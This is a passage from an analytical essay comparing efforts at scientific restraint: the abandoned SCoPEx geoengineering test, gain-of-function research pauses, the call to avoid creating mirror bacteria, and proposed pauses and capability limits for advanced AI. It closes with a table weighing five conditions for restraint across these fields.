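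The team never rescheduled. It told the committee in August 2023 that it had suspended work, and in March 2024 Keutsch gave up the experiment. Shaw and Stock announced in *An Update on SCoPEx* that Harvard would continue its other solar geoengineering research and that scientists would probably use the balloon equipment for unrelated studies. Keith told Frumkin and Peng for *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report* that the experiment had been "blown out of proportion". He compared critics who feared that research would weaken emission cuts to people who oppose airbags because drivers might become slightly more careless.

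The flight itself endangered no one, but the objectors wanted to prevent what they thought it would lead to. That can be reasonable if Gardiner is right that big projects are hard to stop once started. The objectors needed to persuade only a launch company with a reputation to protect, much as the fission committee of 1940 needed to persuade only journal editors. But such pressure works only on people who ask permission, which the start-up Make Sunsets did not do.

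### What governments have done since

Mexico announced a ban on geoengineering experiments in January 2023. African environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism that August, and in July 2025 they asked for a non-use agreement and a UN General Assembly resolution supporting one. The European Parliament also backed a non-use agreement in November 2023, according to the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies*, which lists only sympathetic statements.

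At the UN, each camp has been able to block the other. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a resolution to commission an assessment of geoengineering. In February 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group to examine the risks and opportunities of solar geoengineering. Njagi (2024) reported that the proposal failed after African countries opposed it, and that activists called the result a breakthrough. The UN has approved neither an assessment nor a prohibition. Erbach (2026) finds in *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* that it is not even clear which international body should write the rules.

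In April 2026 the European Union's foreign ministers called for full application of the precautionary principle and promised talks on international rules, including rules for research. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* welcomed this but warned against letting a moratorium on deployment turn into one on research. India's government think tank has set up a working group on the risks and possible rules, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026).

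The campaign has probably made outdoor experiments harder and given African and Pacific governments a shared position to support. It has not stopped normalization. Funding has grown since 2022, and Hiar reports that some mainstream environmental groups now openly call for more research.

### Halting and reviewing gain-of-function research

In January 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make the virus more transmissible. They wanted time to explain the work and let governments decide on rules. The halt lasted a year, with no known breaches. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over for countries that had decided on their rules. US-funded laboratories had to wait a few weeks longer for the government's new criteria.

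The halt held because the field was small, its members knew one another, and everyone expected to resume work. But the people who had agreed to stop also decided when to restart, and they went back to much the same research.

Accidents at American government laboratories revived the dispute in 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with live anthrax. Another CDC laboratory shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories could contain anything.

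In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let 10 of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to mice so that they could test treatments, and officials had not meant to stop that work.

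Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH concluded that it did not cover EcoHealth Alliance's experiments with altered bat coronaviruses, on condition that the researchers stop if a virus grew much better than expected. People still argue about whether that decision was right.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of experiments that could create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen. Reviewers had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risks. The department approved flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018 but did not announce the approvals, which the public learned of from *Science* the following February. When reviews are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they stop any bad experiments.

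In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that would have taken effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused such funding in the United States until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years.

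The order listed seven outcomes that would make research dangerous, several of them similar to the classes the Fink committee had listed in 2003. Researchers still found it hard to tell what the order covered. That summer the NIH told scientists to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis that were very different from the experiments that had started the dispute. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

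### Stopping before anyone can start

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that such an organism might be able to infect people, animals and plants. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond weakly or not at all. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also not attack mirror bacteria.

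The 38 scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed that the danger was not real. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue because these might make long-lasting medicines. Some of the 38, including Kate Adamala, had been interested in creating mirror cells themselves. Adamala gave up her work towards one.

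The scientists had to name the new kind of organism publicly to ask a whole field to avoid it, even though doing so was an obvious information hazard. Because no one could yet build the organism, they had years to win agreement before the idea became useful to an attacker, whereas the physicists of 1939 had only weeks.

The call spread quickly, and in 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Most of the argument has been about which earlier steps should also stop. Researchers who study mirror molecules fear that a wide ban would block useful medicine, while others think that a ban on only the last step would come too late. The recommendations are not binding, and no laboratory with both the ability and the desire to make the organism has yet tested the agreement.

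### Pauses and limits for AI

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in AI training that would last at least six months, include all the key companies and be open to outside checks. It said governments should impose a pause if the companies would not. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory paused training in response, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company that July.

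The pause was to cover systems more powerful than GPT-4, but OpenAI had not disclosed the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so rivals could not be sure when their own systems exceeded that limit. Critics also argued that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, and progress would jump when it ended.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement did not cover existing products, which made it easier to support. It also raised the same problem as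 the legal case against geoengineering, because researchers may not be able to show that a superintelligent system is safe without building something close to one.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

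They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Unlike "superintelligence", perplexity is a number that two companies can compare. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 10 equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next.

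Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A company could then make a model much better at long tasks while its score for predicting text hardly changed.

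Kaplan objects more to how the limit would be measured than to the idea of a limit, and a rival that publishes its figures has at least begun to negotiate. But two companies cannot settle the matter alone, because each, like Joliot in 1939, has reason to insist that every capable laboratory take part, and some of those are in China.

### Five conditions for restraint

Restraint should be easier when few people can do the work, little money depends on it, others can detect violations, it is clear what is forbidden, and nobody has started. The table compares the four fields on these conditions.

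| Condition | Solar geoengineering | Gain-of-function research | Mirror bacteria | Most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | Few for global cooling, many for small tests | Dozens of laboratories | None in 2024 | A small number of companies |
| Commercial stakes | Small but growing | Small | Very small | Enormous |
| Detection | Easy for global cooling, hard for small tests | Hard, except through grant applications | Hard | Partial: data centres are visible, training is not |
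| Clear object | Yes for deployment, no for research | No | Yes for the organism, no for earlier steps | No |
| Work begun | Research and small releases only | Yes | Not on a whole organism | Yes |
| Result so far | One major experiment stopped; no treaty | Temporary halts, then review | Wide agreement, still untested | No agreed limit |

The conditions are consistent with what happened in the two most extreme cases. Scientists agreed on restraint within months for mirror bacteria, which meet most of the conditions, while companies kept building advanced AI, which meets few of them.

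These conditions explain intermediate cases less well. Deploying solar geoengineering has a clear boundary, a large programme would be hard to hide, and no government has begun one. Few could carry it out, since rogue actors are unlikely to gain control of the climate, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026). An agreement should therefore be within reach, yet governments could not agree even to set up an expert group. The conditions leave out whether anyone might come to want the intervention. A country facing deadly heat might strongly want a cooler planet, whereas hardly anyone wants a mirror bacterium.

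The 2012 halt was an exception because it held for a year even though flu researchers had already begun the work, the boundary was vague, and outsiders could not have detected a secret experiment. Its short planned length probably mattered more than any of the five conditions, because nobody had to give up a career. The non-use agreement and the ban on superintelligence require much more, since neither has a fixed end.

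Having few capable actors has not helped much in AI either. A small group can negotiate more easily, but each member knows which rival will gain if it stops. Commercial stakes seem to outweigh the other conditions in AI, although OpenAI's proposal suggests that even a company with very large stakes may want a limit if its competitors accept it too.
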